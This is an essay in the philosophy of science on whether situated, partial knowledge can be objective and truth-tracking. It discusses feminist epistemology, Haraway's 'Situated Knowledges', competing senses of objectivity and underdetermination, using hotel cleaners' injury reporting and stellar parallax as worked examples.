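# Situated knowledge and objectivity: can research be both partial and truth-tracking?

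## The question and its background

Situated knowledge is knowledge that reflects the knower's position: their body, instruments, concepts, social circumstances and interests. It is the central concept of feminist epistemology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*. The problem extends well beyond feminism, because every researcher works from some position. Some philosophers hold that this is no obstacle to objectivity and may even help it. Others answer that we cannot learn how things are from a claim that depends on a perspective.

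Suppose that two investigators want to know whether cleaning hotel rooms hurts the people who do it. One interviews managers and reads the complaints they have received, and the other talks to the cleaners. Scherzer, Rugulies and Krause (2005), in *Work-related pain and injury and barriers to workers' compensation*, surveyed 941 unionized room cleaners in Las Vegas and found that 75% had suffered work-related pain in the past twelve months. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a review of twenty American studies, report that 33% of the cleaners in pain had told company officials. In a group of a hundred cleaners, then, about 75 were in pain and about 25 had told management. Nobody surveyed the managers, but an accurate report based on their accounts and records would show about 25 complaints, while one based on talking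 to the cleaners would show about 75 people in pain. Both reports may be true, since complaints received and pain felt are different things.

The first investigator would be wrong to go on to write that a quarter of the cleaners were in pain, even if every manager spoke candidly. When asked what kept them from reporting an injury, 43% of the cleaners cited the trouble it would cause them, 26% cited fear, and 18% cited not knowing the procedure. Managers' files don't include pain that cleaners never reported. The second investigator's evidence is limited too, because the survey counted any pain that a cleaner felt her work might have caused or made worse. That is good evidence of pain but weaker evidence of its cause.

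A method is truth-tracking if different facts would have led it to different results. The dispute is over whether research can be both partial and truth-tracking, and the answer depends heavily on what "partial" means.

### Two senses of "partial"

Research can be partial because it is limited, covering only some of the facts or showing them from one side. It can also be partial because it is partisan, guided by an interest in one side of a dispute or a commitment to it. The anthropologist James Clifford combined the two senses in his introduction to Clifford and Marcus's *Writing Culture* (1986), when he called ethnographic truths inherently partial, "committed and incomplete". He describes a Cree hunter who came to Montreal to testify about the fate of his hunting lands under a hydroelectric scheme. Asked to take the oath, the hunter hesitated over whether he could tell the truth: "I can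 only tell what I know." His testimony was limited, as he admitted, and partisan, because he stood to lose his land, but neither fact makes anything he told the court false.

Being limited and being partisan can easily occur separately. A thermometer in one corner of a warehouse measures the temperature only there, but it isn't partisan. A defence lawyer is partisan even after reading every page of the case file, when nothing in the file is missing from their view.

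The two senses of "partial" also call for different remedies. Adding the cleaners' reports to the managers' fills a gap in coverage, but it does little about an investigator whom the hotel pays to find few injuries, since that person can pick whatever suits the hotel from both sets. An argument that works for one sense may also fail for the other. Nobody can look from everywhere at once, so all research is limited. It does not follow that all research takes sides, still less that researchers may as well pick the right side and support it. Critics can make the reverse mistake, distrusting someone who has seen only part of a thing on the grounds that partisans often deceive themselves.

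An interest may lead researchers to a topic that others neglect and leave them with results that are incomplete but correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist epistemology counts a bias (a systematic leaning in inquiry) as limiting but not erroneous if the research programme it shapes avoids clear error and has some empirical successes, while rival programmes also avoid clear error and succeed elsewhere. This test depends on results, so nobody can apply it until the research is well under way. A researcher's motives alone are not enough to establish whether a bias is limiting or erroneous.

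### Truth, belief and justification

"Depends on a perspective" is also ambiguous, because a person's belief, the justification for that belief, or its truth could be what depends on the perspective. A perspective here means the position, instruments, concepts and assumptions from which someone represents a thing.

A patient with chest pain may fear a heart attack while a doctor, relying on different background beliefs, diagnoses heartburn. What each believes depends on their perspective. Their justification may as well, because the patient feels the pain and the doctor has seen many similar cases, so each has reasons that the other lacks. But whether the patient is having a heart attack doesn't depend on either perspective, so at most one of them is right, even if both are reasonable.

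Other differences of perspective involve no conflict. A thief sees a lock as an obstacle and its owner sees it as a source of security, and both are right, because each describes the lock's relation to a different person.

The encyclopedia entry, from which both examples come, lists many aspects of a person's situation that affect what they claim to know, including bodily position, emotions, skills and relations to other inquirers. These affect people's access to information, how they describe what they find, and even their standards of justification. The entry expressly leaves aside which of the resulting claims are true or warranted. It therefore shows that belief depends on perspective, which hardly anyone disputes. The claim that truth also depends on perspective is much stronger, and variation in belief is poor evidence for it, because people also hold different beliefs about matters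 on which most of them are mistaken.

Justification is the hard case. If what counts as a good reason varied from one position to another, and there were no neutral way to rank the standards, two inquirers could be fully justified in contradictory conclusions and neither could show the other to be wrong. Philosophers call this view epistemic relativism. A critic of situated knowledge can argue that perspectival justification leads to epistemic relativism without accusing anyone of thinking that truth is relative. Two ideas from the philosophy of science have made that worry seem pressing.

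### Theory-ladenness

Observation is theory-laden if what people observe depends partly on concepts and assumptions they already hold. The philosopher N. R. Hanson argued in 1958 that it is, and Thomas Kuhn made the idea famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* separates two claims in Kuhn. The first is that the meaning of the words used to report observations depends on theory. "Mass" and "length" mean different things in Newton's mechanics and in Einstein's, so a report using either word already depends on a theory. The second is that theory affects perception itself. At dusk Tycho Brahe, who thought the Earth stands still, sees the sun sink behind the horizon, while the Copernican Johannes Kepler sees the horizon rise towards a stationary sun.

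The hotel cleaners illustrate the claim about meaning. If "injury" covers any pain that a worker attributes to her job, about 75 in a hundred cleaners had one. An insurer may count only accepted claims. Scherzer and colleagues found that 20% of the cleaners had filed for workers' compensation and that 35% of their claims were denied, which leaves about 13 in a hundred if each filed once. The choice of concept therefore largely determines the number, but once the concept is fixed, the investigator cannot choose the number.

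The claim about perception is more contentious, and the sunset example supports it less than it first seems to. Brahe and Kepler could still have agreed on the minute at which the gap between sun and horizon closed. To show that observation cannot settle a dispute between two theories, one would have to show that their defenders share no such description, and the example does not show this. People with a theory also do not always see what it leads them to expect. The Copernicans expected the stars to shift over the year, but for a long time nobody could see the shift.

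### Underdetermination

Underdetermination is the idea that the available evidence may not be enough to settle what to believe. The standard illustration is that astronomers in the 16th century could not detect annual parallax. If the Earth travels round the sun, a star should appear in slightly different directions at different times of year, just as near objects shift against far ones when an observer moves. Geocentrists took the absence of this shift as evidence that the Earth stands still, while heliocentrists took it as evidence that the stars are very far away.

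Geocentrists and heliocentrists were both reasoning validly. Let H be the hypothesis that the Earth orbits the sun, and A the assumption that the stars are near enough for the instruments of the day to show a shift. H and A together imply that astronomers will see parallax. They did not see it, so at least one of H and A is false. Logic alone doesn't determine which, so the geocentrist can keep A and reject H, while the heliocentrist keeps H and rejects A.

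Heliocentrists had to accept that the stars were very far away, and the minimum distance is easy to work out. If r is the distance from the Earth to the sun and d the distance to a star, the parallax is an angle of about r/d radians. If an instrument that can detect one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree, or about 1/3,400 of a radian) shows no parallax, the star must be at least 3,400 times as far away as the sun. This was hard to accept, though it had a precedent. Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* recounts that Ptolemy had already argued from the lack of any *daily* parallax that the Earth is a point compared with the distance of the stars. Copernicus had to treat the Earth's whole orbit in the same way.

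The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the general argument early in the 20th century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it from physics to all knowledge. A hypothesis has observable consequences only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about instruments and surroundings. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the group is wrong, but not what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two examples. When Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, attributed the deviation to an undiscovered planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The deviation remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

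Something besides the evidence in hand guided those choices. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that people who conclude from this that interests or politics decide what scientists believe are confusing weak and strong forms of underdetermination. In the weak form, the evidence available now does not single out one hypothesis by logic alone. In the strong form, no possible evidence ever would, and all the surviving hypotheses are equally reasonable. The historical cases support the weak form. The parallax dispute, for example, was underdetermined only until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni at about a third of a second of arc, some two hundred times too small for an instrument that can measure nothing finer than one minute. Even weak evidence rules out some options. In the encyclopedia's example, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at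 $2 each. The total leaves several combinations open, but it rules out six oranges.

The hotel managers' figures pose the same problem as the parallax case, because few complaints are evidence of little pain only if cleaners in pain complain. Kyung and colleagues found that this is a bad assumption about American workers in general. Across the studies they reviewed, between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to management or to compensation programmes, a range that is wide partly because the studies measured reporting in different ways. But an investigator who doubts the assumption can ask the cleaners about their pain, without waiting three centuries for a better instrument as astronomers did.

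### The dispute in the 1980s

By the 1980s a number of sociologists had drawn much bolder conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) groups them as social constructivists. They shared a methodological rule that explanations of why scientists accept an idea should not privilege the factors that count as evidence over other causes. Members of the Strong Programme, among them Barry Barnes and David Bloor, used professional interests and political ideologies to explain how controversies ended. Others went into laboratories as ethnographers. Karin Knorr Cetina spent a year with plant scientists at Berkeley, and Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a neuroendocrinology laboratory at the Salk Institute. They later argued that philosophers' analyses of truth and evidence were irrelevant to understanding scientific knowledge.

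Harry Collins made the sharpest argument on this side, drawing on attempts in the 1970s to detect gravitational waves. Researchers needed to know that the detector worked to judge whether a result was correct, but they needed to know that it gave correct results to judge whether it worked, and nobody yet knew what the correct result was. Collins concluded that facts alone do not break this circle, and that careers, interests and hopes for future work help to break it. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that experimenters can break it in other ways, such as calibrating the apparatus and eliminating possible sources of error. Collins answered that what passes for reasonable is itself a social matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on objectivity points out that Franklin did not show that the facts alone fix experimental results. Truth-tracking does not require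 this, because a result can have social causes and still be one that would have come out differently had the facts been different.

Philosophers confident in scientific method, including Laudan, James Brown, Alvin Goldman and Susan Haack, opposed the sociologists. They held that scientists are persuaded by what they take to be the best evidence, and that science is bad when other considerations win. Wylie, Potter and Bauchspies (2009), in *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, trace the related hostility to feminist work, from Haack and others, to a sharp division between discovery, where interests may suggest questions and hypotheses, and justification, where only evidence may decide among the answers. The division is useful but less sharp than it looks. For example, deciding whom to interview in a hotel seems to belong to discovery, yet it determines which evidence researchers have to weigh.

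Feminists who studied science had reasons to want something from each camp. They wanted to show that social forces had shaped claims about women, and they also wanted to say that many of those claims were false. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, wrote of holding on to both ends of the pole at once. The philosopher Sandra Harding had sorted the available positions two years earlier, in a division that became standard:

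- **Feminist empiricism** justifies claims by experience. In the simple version that Harding criticized, sexist bias is an error, and scientists can remove it by applying their existing methods properly.
- **Feminist standpoint theory** credits some socially situated perspectives, usually those of subordinated groups, with an advantage on certain subjects.
- **Feminist postmodernism** holds that perspectives are many and shifting and that none transcends its situation. Its defenders doubt that women share a single point of view at all.

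In the hotel case, a simple empiricist would correct the sampling. A standpoint theorist would start from the cleaners' working lives and expect to learn things about the hotel that managers miss. A postmodernist would ask who "the cleaners" are, in a sample that was 99% female and 76% Hispanic, and whether one voice could speak for them.

These are no longer three separate camps, a change Harding predicted and encouraged. Most standpoint theorists have stopped looking for a single feminist standpoint, and in 2003 Alison Wylie described a consensus that no standpoint is automatically privileged. Feminist empiricists now stress that all knowers are situated and that facts and values affect each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist epistemology reports that disagreements between the two groups have become hard to find, and in 2010 Kristen Intemann proposed merging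 the two positions as "feminist standpoint empiricism".

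## What objectivity has meant

People praise claims, procedures, persons and communities as objective, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. An objective claim about injuries among hotel cleaners is accurate. An objective procedure for counting those injuries gives the same total whoever does the counting. An objective investigator doesn't let a wish for a low total affect the result, and an objective research community considers criticism of that result. The historian Lorraine Daston called modern usage of the word "hopelessly but revealingly confused" in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (Daston, 1992). The confusion matters because a claim that depends on a perspective may fail to be objective in one sense and still be objective in the others.

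### Faithfulness to facts

On the simplest account, a claim is objective if it correctly describes some part of the world. A careful investigator who makes an honest mistake has therefore not produced an objective claim. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen notes in *Values and Objectivity* that this account often also requires the claim to be aperspectival, meaning that it does not depend on any particular perspective. The height of a tree, for instance, is the same whichever side we view it from.

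The American philosopher Thomas Nagel called the resulting ideal "the view from nowhere" in his 1986 book of that name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on objectivity gives his route to it in three steps, which a warm room can illustrate:

1. Things around us cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. The air in the room makes a visitor feel warm.
2. The same qualities also affect other things, and they can exist when nobody perceives them. The air softens butter when the room is empty. The true nature of the quality must therefore be separable from the way it appears to us, and need not resemble it.
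3. We form a conception of that nature that does not rely on any perspective. Here it would be the average energy of moving molecules, not a feeling of warmth.

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. They show at most that things have natures that don't depend on our perceptions, which leaves open whether we can describe those natures without relying on our senses, instruments and concepts. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas accepts that the world exists independently of human knowers, but adds that this does not make our knowledge of it independent of us.

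The British philosopher Bernard Williams had described much the same ideal in 1985 as the "absolute conception" of the world. He required this conception to explain how different perspectives on the world are possible, and how the conception itself is possible. Suppose two people lie on the ground and look at a 20-metre tree, one from 20 metres away and the other from 100. The angle θ that the tree fills in an observer's view is given by tan θ = h/d, where h is the tree's height and d is the observer's distance from it. The nearer observer measures 45 degrees and the farther one about 11. They seem to disagree about the tree's size, but each can calculate its height as d tan θ, and both get 20 metres. A single description that mentions neither observer settles the dispute and explains why the tree looks bigger to one of them. It also lets them predict that the tree will fill about 6 degrees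 from 200 metres away.

The encyclopedia entry objects that the absolute conception is at best sufficient for these purposes, not necessary. People can end a dispute by agreeing that the most senior person is always right, and they can predict successfully with a false theory. The point about prediction is sound, since navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns round the Earth. The point about disputes is weaker, because deferring to rank ends an argument without establishing who was right. Still, agreement in the tree example requires less than Williams's ideal, because both observers measured from somewhere, in units people had chosen, and still agreed on the height.

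Much ordinary knowledge would also fail to qualify as objective. The view from nowhere leaves out colour, which depends on eyes as well as surfaces. It therefore excludes the claim "Swans are white", even though anyone can check it and the discovery of a black swan refuted it as a generalisation.

### How the word acquired its meanings

"Objective" once meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. Medieval philosophers applied it chiefly to objects of thought, and in the 17th century Descartes still wrote of the "objective reality" of ideas. In the late 18th century, Immanuel Kant revived the term to describe the preconditions of experience, such as space, time and causality. Daston credits the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who misread Kant, with bringing the familiar contrast between objective and subjective into English in 1817. Coleridge called nature objective and the self subjective,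 but he did not regard the subjective as a fault.

The wish to escape one's own perspective came from moral philosophy and art criticism. David Hume told critics to forget their friendship or enmity with an author. Adam Smith told anyone weighing their own interests against a stranger's to look "with the eyes of a third person" connected to neither. Smith's ideal judge ended up above all particular points of view. Hume wanted the critic to be able to take up many of them, which a person can do without coming close to a view from nowhere.

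Scientists of the time placed little value on either ideal, because they judged a report partly by its author's skill and standing. When the Paris Academy of Sciences failed to reproduce Johann Bernoulli's glowing barometers, its secretary blamed the oddity of nature rather than doubt such an eminent witness. The same academy remained unconvinced by the many accurate reports of meteorite falls that came from illiterate peasants.

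By the middle of the 19th century, researchers were combining measurements from many countries and could no longer rely on knowing one another. They came to want interchangeable observers, whose nationality, training and eyesight made no difference to the result. Daston calls this ideal aperspectival objectivity. She argues that because of it, observers stopped recording details that help a reader judge an observation, such as whether they had a head cold or the telescope wobbled, and that skill lost standing. The physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, for example, wanted recording instruments to replace the physician's finger on the pulse, partly because even an expert could not put into words what the finger felt.

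Mechanical objectivity was a separate ideal of the same century. In *Objectivity* (2007), a history of scientific images, Daston and Peter Galison connect it with a new picture of the observer as active and wilful. As Koskinen recounts, they describe a fear that scientists might "prettify, idealize, and, in the worst case, regularize observations to fit theoretical expectations". Scientists therefore tried to leave as little as possible to the person making the picture, and photography seemed ideal for this. Mechanical objectivity was meant to remove the tendency to interpret and embellish, which everyone shares, rather than the individual quirks that aperspectival objectivity was meant to remove.

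An instrument can remove an observer's discretion without removing assumptions. A thermometer turns temperature into the length of a column of fluid, but early researchers needed a thermometer they already trusted to check how length varied with temperature. Thermometers filled with mercury, air and water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points. According to the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers chose air thermometers because their results agreed best with each other. This choice relied on the modest assumption that a thing has only one temperature at a time.

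### One concept or several?

Douglas concludes that "objectivity" now has at least eight senses, none of which reduces to another. She includes only senses that people can check in practice, and sorts them by what one has to examine: how people interact with the world, how an individual reasons, or how a group reaches agreement. In every sense, objectivity is a matter of degree.

| Sense | What one checks | How it can fall short |
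|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | Whether people can reliably use the result to do other things | They may hold false theories about the thing they are using |
| Convergent | Whether independent methods give the same result | The methods may share a hidden source of error |
| Detached | Whether the reasoner has put wishes in place of evidence | An honest reasoner may trust a faulty instrument |
| Value-free | Whether any values entered the reasoning | Researchers may hide value judgements that they have to make |
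| Value-neutral | Whether the reasoner took a balanced position among contested values | Some values, such as racist ones, deserve no place in the balance |
| Procedural | Whether anyone who follows the procedure gets the same outcome | The rules may leave out relevant evidence |
| Concordant | Whether competent observers agree | They may share an illusion |
| Interactive | Whether people have argued the matter out | The group may be too like-minded to notice a shared bias |

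The hotel files from the opening example show that a measure can be objective in one of these senses but not in another. Any clerk who counts the complaints will get the same total, so the count has high procedural objectivity, but as a measure of pain it does not converge with the survey of the cleaners. Convergence can also come from one person's observations, as when someone identifies a bird by sight and reaches the same identification from its song.

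Douglas counts 42 possible ways of reducing a sense in one group to a sense in another, and discusses only the most plausible. Her examples show that passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the rest, but they don't show that "objectivity" has eight meanings. A doctor can diagnose a fracture by X-ray or by touch, and neither method guarantees the result of the other, but "fracture" means the same thing in both cases.

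In *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2023) builds his reply on this distinction. He defends something close to faithfulness to facts as the core meaning of objectivity. A representation is objective if it contains only what derives from its object, with no distortion from the person who made it. Procedures, people and institutions are objective if they produce such representations. On this view, most of Douglas's senses of objectivity are signs of it or means of achieving it. He compares them to the different ways of measuring length, which is still a single concept.

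Hoyningen-Huene thinks a report can be objective even if it depends partly on the observer. A short-sighted birdwatcher will report fewer details than one with excellent eyesight, and her report may still be objective, but she must not attribute to the birds anything that did not come from them. He also requires balance. Suppose 10,000 people attend a demonstration and 100 of them riot. A report that describes the rioters at length and barely mentions anyone else may be true in every sentence, but it isn't objective, because it makes the demonstration seem violent.

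The birdwatcher's report is only limited, while the report on the demonstration is misleading because of what its author chose to include. But whether a report is balanced depends on the question it is meant to answer. An insurer's report on the damage, for example, could rightly be almost entirely about the rioters. Readers therefore need to know the question before they can call a report one-sided, and the question will reflect somebody's interests.

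His account also separates faithfulness from the view from nowhere. In everyday life, a report that a cupboard contains one blue sweater and two green ones is objective if that is what the cupboard contains. A physicist can describe how the same surfaces absorb and reflect light without mentioning colour. The core meaning of "objective" is the same in both cases, but what counts as a property of the object changes. The drawback is that people who disagree about what is real will also disagree about which reports are objective, and they cannot settle the matter by appealing to the concept of objectivity.

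Koskinen offers a different way to unify the senses of objectivity. In *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity* (2018) and *Objectivity in contexts* (2020), she argues that to call something objective is to say that we rely on it and that others can safely do so too. The reason must be that we believe someone has averted or reduced important risks of error that arise from our imperfections as knowers, such as wishful thinking or a bias shared by a whole community. Douglas's senses of objectivity refer either to risks of this kind or to ways of reducing them.

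Koskinen speaks of reliance where Douglas speaks of trust, because a method can disappoint us but not betray us. She also defines objectivity by what is absent. If objectivity meant having every feature that makes research good, a researcher who had not heard of some relevant data would lack it. But we would not ordinarily call her unobjective if she took the data into account as soon as she learned of them.

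Hoyningen-Huene objects that reliance is only a consequence of objectivity, since we can rely on a person who keeps promises without calling that person objective. This example counts against Douglas's appeal to trust more than against Koskinen's account, which restricts the kind of reliance. His broader point is harder to answer, because the risks are risks of error, and an investigator can be wrong about injuries only if there is something about them to get right. Koskinen deliberately avoids referring to things as they are independently of us, so that people can apply her account. This makes it a good account of how we decide what to call objective. But it does not specify which risks are important or which methods reduce them, as she says, and it still seems to presuppose some notion of faithfulness to facts.

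Nancy Cartwright and four colleagues doubt that the concept has this much unity. According to Koskinen, their book *The Tangle of Science* treats objectivity as a *Ballung* concept (from a German word for a cluster), meaning one that is abstract, imprecise and highly dependent on context. On this view, it would be more useful to say separately what would make a blood test and an ethnographer's field notes objective, and a mistake to look for one definition that fits both. This view fits the variety in how people ordinarily use the word, but it helps less when they disagree about whether something belongs in the cluster, as defenders and critics of situated knowledge do.

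### Whether to drop the word

Some philosophers would rather do without the word "objectivity". In *Let's not talk about objectivity*, a chapter in Padovani, Richardson and Tsou's *Objectivity in Science* (2015), the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called "objective" an elevator word, like "true". Someone who says "It is true that the cat is on the mat" has moved up a level, from talking about the cat to talking about a statement. Hacking preferred ground-level questions. He thought it an excellent question whether we can trust medical research that drug companies pay for, but saw no gain in asking whose climate research meets the standards of scientific objectivity. When the word is useful, he argued, it rules out particular vices, such as deliberate bias or a refusal to listen to criticism.

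Koskinen reports that Matthew Brown reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by posing a dilemma. Brown argued that objectivity is a harmful ideal if it means freedom from values, and that if it means all the other things philosophers have proposed, it is a list of unrelated virtues that would be better named one by one. Koskinen replies that philosophers have long debated whether moral values themselves can be objective, so the word cannot always mean freedom from values. Brown's second option is also open to question, because the virtues are unrelated only if Hoyningen-Huene and Koskinen are both wrong about what connects them.

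Hacking's advice is good when we can ask a more specific question. We learn more about a study of hotel injuries by asking who paid for it and whom the investigators interviewed than by asking whether it was objective. But the claim that situated knowledge cannot be objective is general, and nobody can assess it without first asking what "objective" means here.

### Objectivity and power

Feminist and postcolonial critics make the more serious complaint that claims to objectivity protect the powerful. Koskinen quotes several of them. The psychiatrist and anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon wrote in 1961 that for the colonized subject, "objectivity is always directed against him". In *Orientalism* (1978), Edward Said objected to the assumption that Muslims and Arabs cannot be objective but Western scholars writing about them are, "by the mere fact of their Westernness". The legal scholar Catharine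 MacKinnon argued in 1987 that objectivity is the theory of knowledge that goes with objectification (treating people as things), and that male dominance is its politics.

Their reasoning starts from the observation that people in power often describe their own view as objective. This makes the view seem neutral, as if it came from no position, and hides the interests it serves. Anyone who disagrees and admits to speaking from a position then looks biased in comparison. One could draw the modest conclusion that many claims to objectivity are false. MacKinnon draws the stronger conclusion that objectivity is only this use of power and that we should reject it as an ideal.

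Mary Hawkesworth answered MacKinnon in 1994 that objectivity has no necessary connection to objectification. Researchers have often treated people badly in the name of objectivity, but trying to be objective need not lead anyone to do so. Sally Haslanger similarly distinguishes assumed objectivity from genuine objectivity. Abuse of an ideal doesn't refute it, and critics usually need the ideal to describe the abuse. Said, for example, objects that Western historians exempted themselves from a standard they held others to, and his objection has force only if the standard was worth meeting.

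The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd found a similar double standard in her own discipline. In 1995 she observed that most philosophers had given up on impartial access, free of any perspective, to what is "Really Real", yet many still appealed to it when they accused feminist philosophers of lacking objectivity. Her argument supports the modest conclusion because it shows philosophers using the word "objectivity" to attack others' work. It also removes an unfair objection to feminist work, but it doesn't establish whether any particular feminist claim is true.

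The ideal does not always favour the powerful, either. The Paris academicians ignored the peasants who reported meteorites because they judged witnesses by rank and education. A rule that made observers interchangeable would have helped the peasants. The philosopher Guy Axtell, in *Objectivity Rehabilitated* (2016), says that most feminist philosophers of science have tried to repair the concept of objectivity. He gives the example of Julie Nelson, who argues that mainstream economics rests on masculine ideas of what is valuable. One result is that economic statistics leave out domestic labour. Nelson wants to make economics more objective by freeing it from one-sided assumptions. She objects that economists have been unfaithful to the facts by presenting part of the economy as the whole.

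### What dependence on a perspective rules out

The argument against situated knowledge is often that objective knowledge does not depend on any perspective, all research depends on some perspective, and so no research produces objective knowledge. The argument is valid, and if "objective" refers to Williams's absolute conception, its first premise is true by definition. Anyone who accepts the second premise must then give up the absolute conception as a description of what researchers produce. Douglas leaves this sense of "objective" off her list because we cannot check whether knowledge is independent of all human knowers. The best check she can suggest is comparing our knowledge with that of non-human knowers, if we meet any.

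For most of the other senses, the first premise is false. The far observer's measurement of the tree depended on the observer's position, but the resulting claim that the tree is 20 metres tall was still faithful to the facts. Convergent objectivity requires more than one approach to the same thing, so it depends on having several perspectives. Interactive objectivity likewise needs people who see things differently enough to correct each other. Somebody had to develop the instruments and concepts that a biologist may use to manipulate a cell receptor reliably, but that doesn't make the manipulation less reliable.

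Detached objectivity is also compatible with being partial, as long as "partial" means limited. A cleaner who has seen only one hotel can keep her wishes apart from her evidence as well as anyone. If she is seeking compensation, she has a reason to want a particular answer, as does a manager who would have to pay. They may then find detachment harder, but it is still possible. Whether either of them could also reason free of values depends on whether every perspective involves values, which is a separate dispute.

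The ideal of the interchangeable observer is harder to defend. Suppose cleaners will admit to being in pain when another cleaner asks, but not when a manager does. A cleaner and a manager who use the same questionnaire will then get different answers, and the procedure will fail Douglas's procedural test. An investigator who passed the test by accepting only the answers both interviewers obtained would discard the better evidence. The economist Amartya Sen's notion of positional objectivity, which Axtell mentions, partly solves this problem by making the observer's position part of the result. Any research team can test the claim "Cleaners report this much pain to other cleaners" by sending a cleaner to ask.

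The critic can still make a weaker claim, that dependence on a perspective makes errors more likely or harder to detect. That may well be true of some perspectives and questions. But it is a claim about how often particular methods go wrong, so nobody can establish it from the meaning of "objective".

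## Haraway's argument for situated knowledges

The American biologist and historian of science Donna Haraway made the best-known argument that a partial perspective can be a source of objectivity. She first presented *Situated Knowledges* in San Francisco in March 1987, as a commentary on Harding's book *The Science Question in Feminism*, and published it as an essay the next year. In *Donna Haraway's Metatheory of Science and Religion*, William Grassie traces the essay's new account of objectivity to Harding's criticism of Haraway's earlier, strongly social constructionist approach to science.

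That approach had attracted Haraway because showing that people made a scientific claim under particular historical conditions also shows that others can contest it. But if every claim is only a move in a struggle for power, then so is every feminist claim. Haraway joked that feminists had ended up with one more excuse for not learning any physics since Newton's. She wanted them to give a better account of the world, which takes more than showing that existing accounts have a history.

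Haraway therefore set out to hold three commitments together. She wanted to treat all knowledge claims, and the people who make them, as historically contingent, meaning that both would have been different in other circumstances. She wanted feminists to examine their own tools for making meaning as critically as they examined other people's. And she wanted a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She called the combination both contradictory and necessary, but it is contradictory only if the truth of a claim is as contingent as the making of it. Bessel could not have measured the parallax of 61 Cygni without a 19th-century instrument and a concept that astronomers might never have developed, yet the star's distance depended on neither.

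### Vision and the god trick

Philosophers have often used sight as a model for knowledge, and many feminists distrusted the model because an observer can look at others without being seen. Haraway kept it but insisted that all vision is embodied, in an organ or a machine. She describes walking her dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with few cells for colour vision and a large part of its brain devoted to smell. An insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera also pick up some differences and miss others.

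Haraway uses images of the outer planets to show how much can happen between an object and a picture of it. Space probes sent back digital signals, which people on Earth assembled into colour-enhanced images. The National Geographic Society printed these in its centenary volume as if readers were seeing the planets for themselves. Haraway objects that this presentation hid the work that went into the images. Somebody had to choose the colours, but it doesn't follow that somebody chose the planets' features, and she does not say so.

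Haraway called this pretence "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She objected more to the authority people gain by speaking as if they had reached a view from nowhere than to the philosophical ideal itself. She thought hardly any working scientists believed in that ideal, and that those who believed in it were mostly outsiders to science, including "a few very trusting philosophers".

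Haraway also rejected relativism, as a second god trick, "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She gives her reasoning only briefly, but it seems to have two parts. First, to judge that all positions give equally good views, a relativist would have to compare them from a place outside them all, which nobody can occupy. Second, the judgement excuses everyone from answering criticism. If a hotel manager's view that few cleaners are hurt is right from where the manager stands, the cleaners have nothing to object to.

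The point about criticism is good, but the point about comparison works only against relativists who claim to know that all positions are equal. A more cautious relativist could say, from one particular position, "I know of no neutral way to rank these standards." This relativist doesn't claim an overview of all positions, so an opponent would have to offer a way to rank the standards.

### Moving, connecting and translating

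If everyone sees from somewhere, and some views are better than others, inquirers have a reason to look from other positions. Haraway calls this mobile positioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as trying to see things from many other perspectives. She adds that people must answer for such moves. For example, an investigator who cleans hotel rooms for a week will learn how heavy the mattresses are but not what it is like to depend on the job, and she shouldn't write as if she knows.

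Haraway thought people could share a view without becoming the same because no one's self is unified or finished. Trächtler (2024), in *The world as witty agent*, gives the example of a scientist who is oppressed as a woman but dominant as a white, central European member of the upper class. She has something in common with people in very different positions. Haraway calls this overlap partial connection, and says it allows a knower to join with another, "to see together without claiming to be another". The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't depend on her theory of the self, since people with perfectly unified selves could also learn from one another's reports.

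Sharing what they learn requires translation, which here includes putting one group's knowledge into another group's terms. Suppose a cleaner says that her back always gives out by Thursday. A survey might record this as work-related pain in the past twelve months, which makes it comparable with other people's answers but loses the day, which may be a clue that the strain builds up over the week. Haraway accepted that translation is always interpretive and partial. She objected when one group could force everyone else to translate into its language, and compared this to how money reduces different goods to a price. In the hotel, this would happen if pain counted only once an insurer had accepted a claim for it.

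### The argument and its premises

Haraway wrote that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", and that feminist objectivity simply means situated knowledges, a line that Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, placed at the head of her own account of "strong objectivity". The essay doesn't set out the reasoning in steps, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. People see only from somewhere, through eyes, instruments and concepts that actively shape what they see, and the same is true of knowing in general.
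2. If people hide the position from which they make a claim, others cannot call that claim to account.
3. Inquiry is objective only if others can call its claims to account.
4. Therefore only located knowledge can be objective.

"Located" must mean that others can find out what the knower's position is. If it meant only that the knower has a position, every claim would qualify, including the ones Haraway attacks. The argument is valid with the first meaning. The two premises about accountability are enough to show that objective claims don't hide their positions, and the premise about seeing rules out the reply that some claims have no position to hide.

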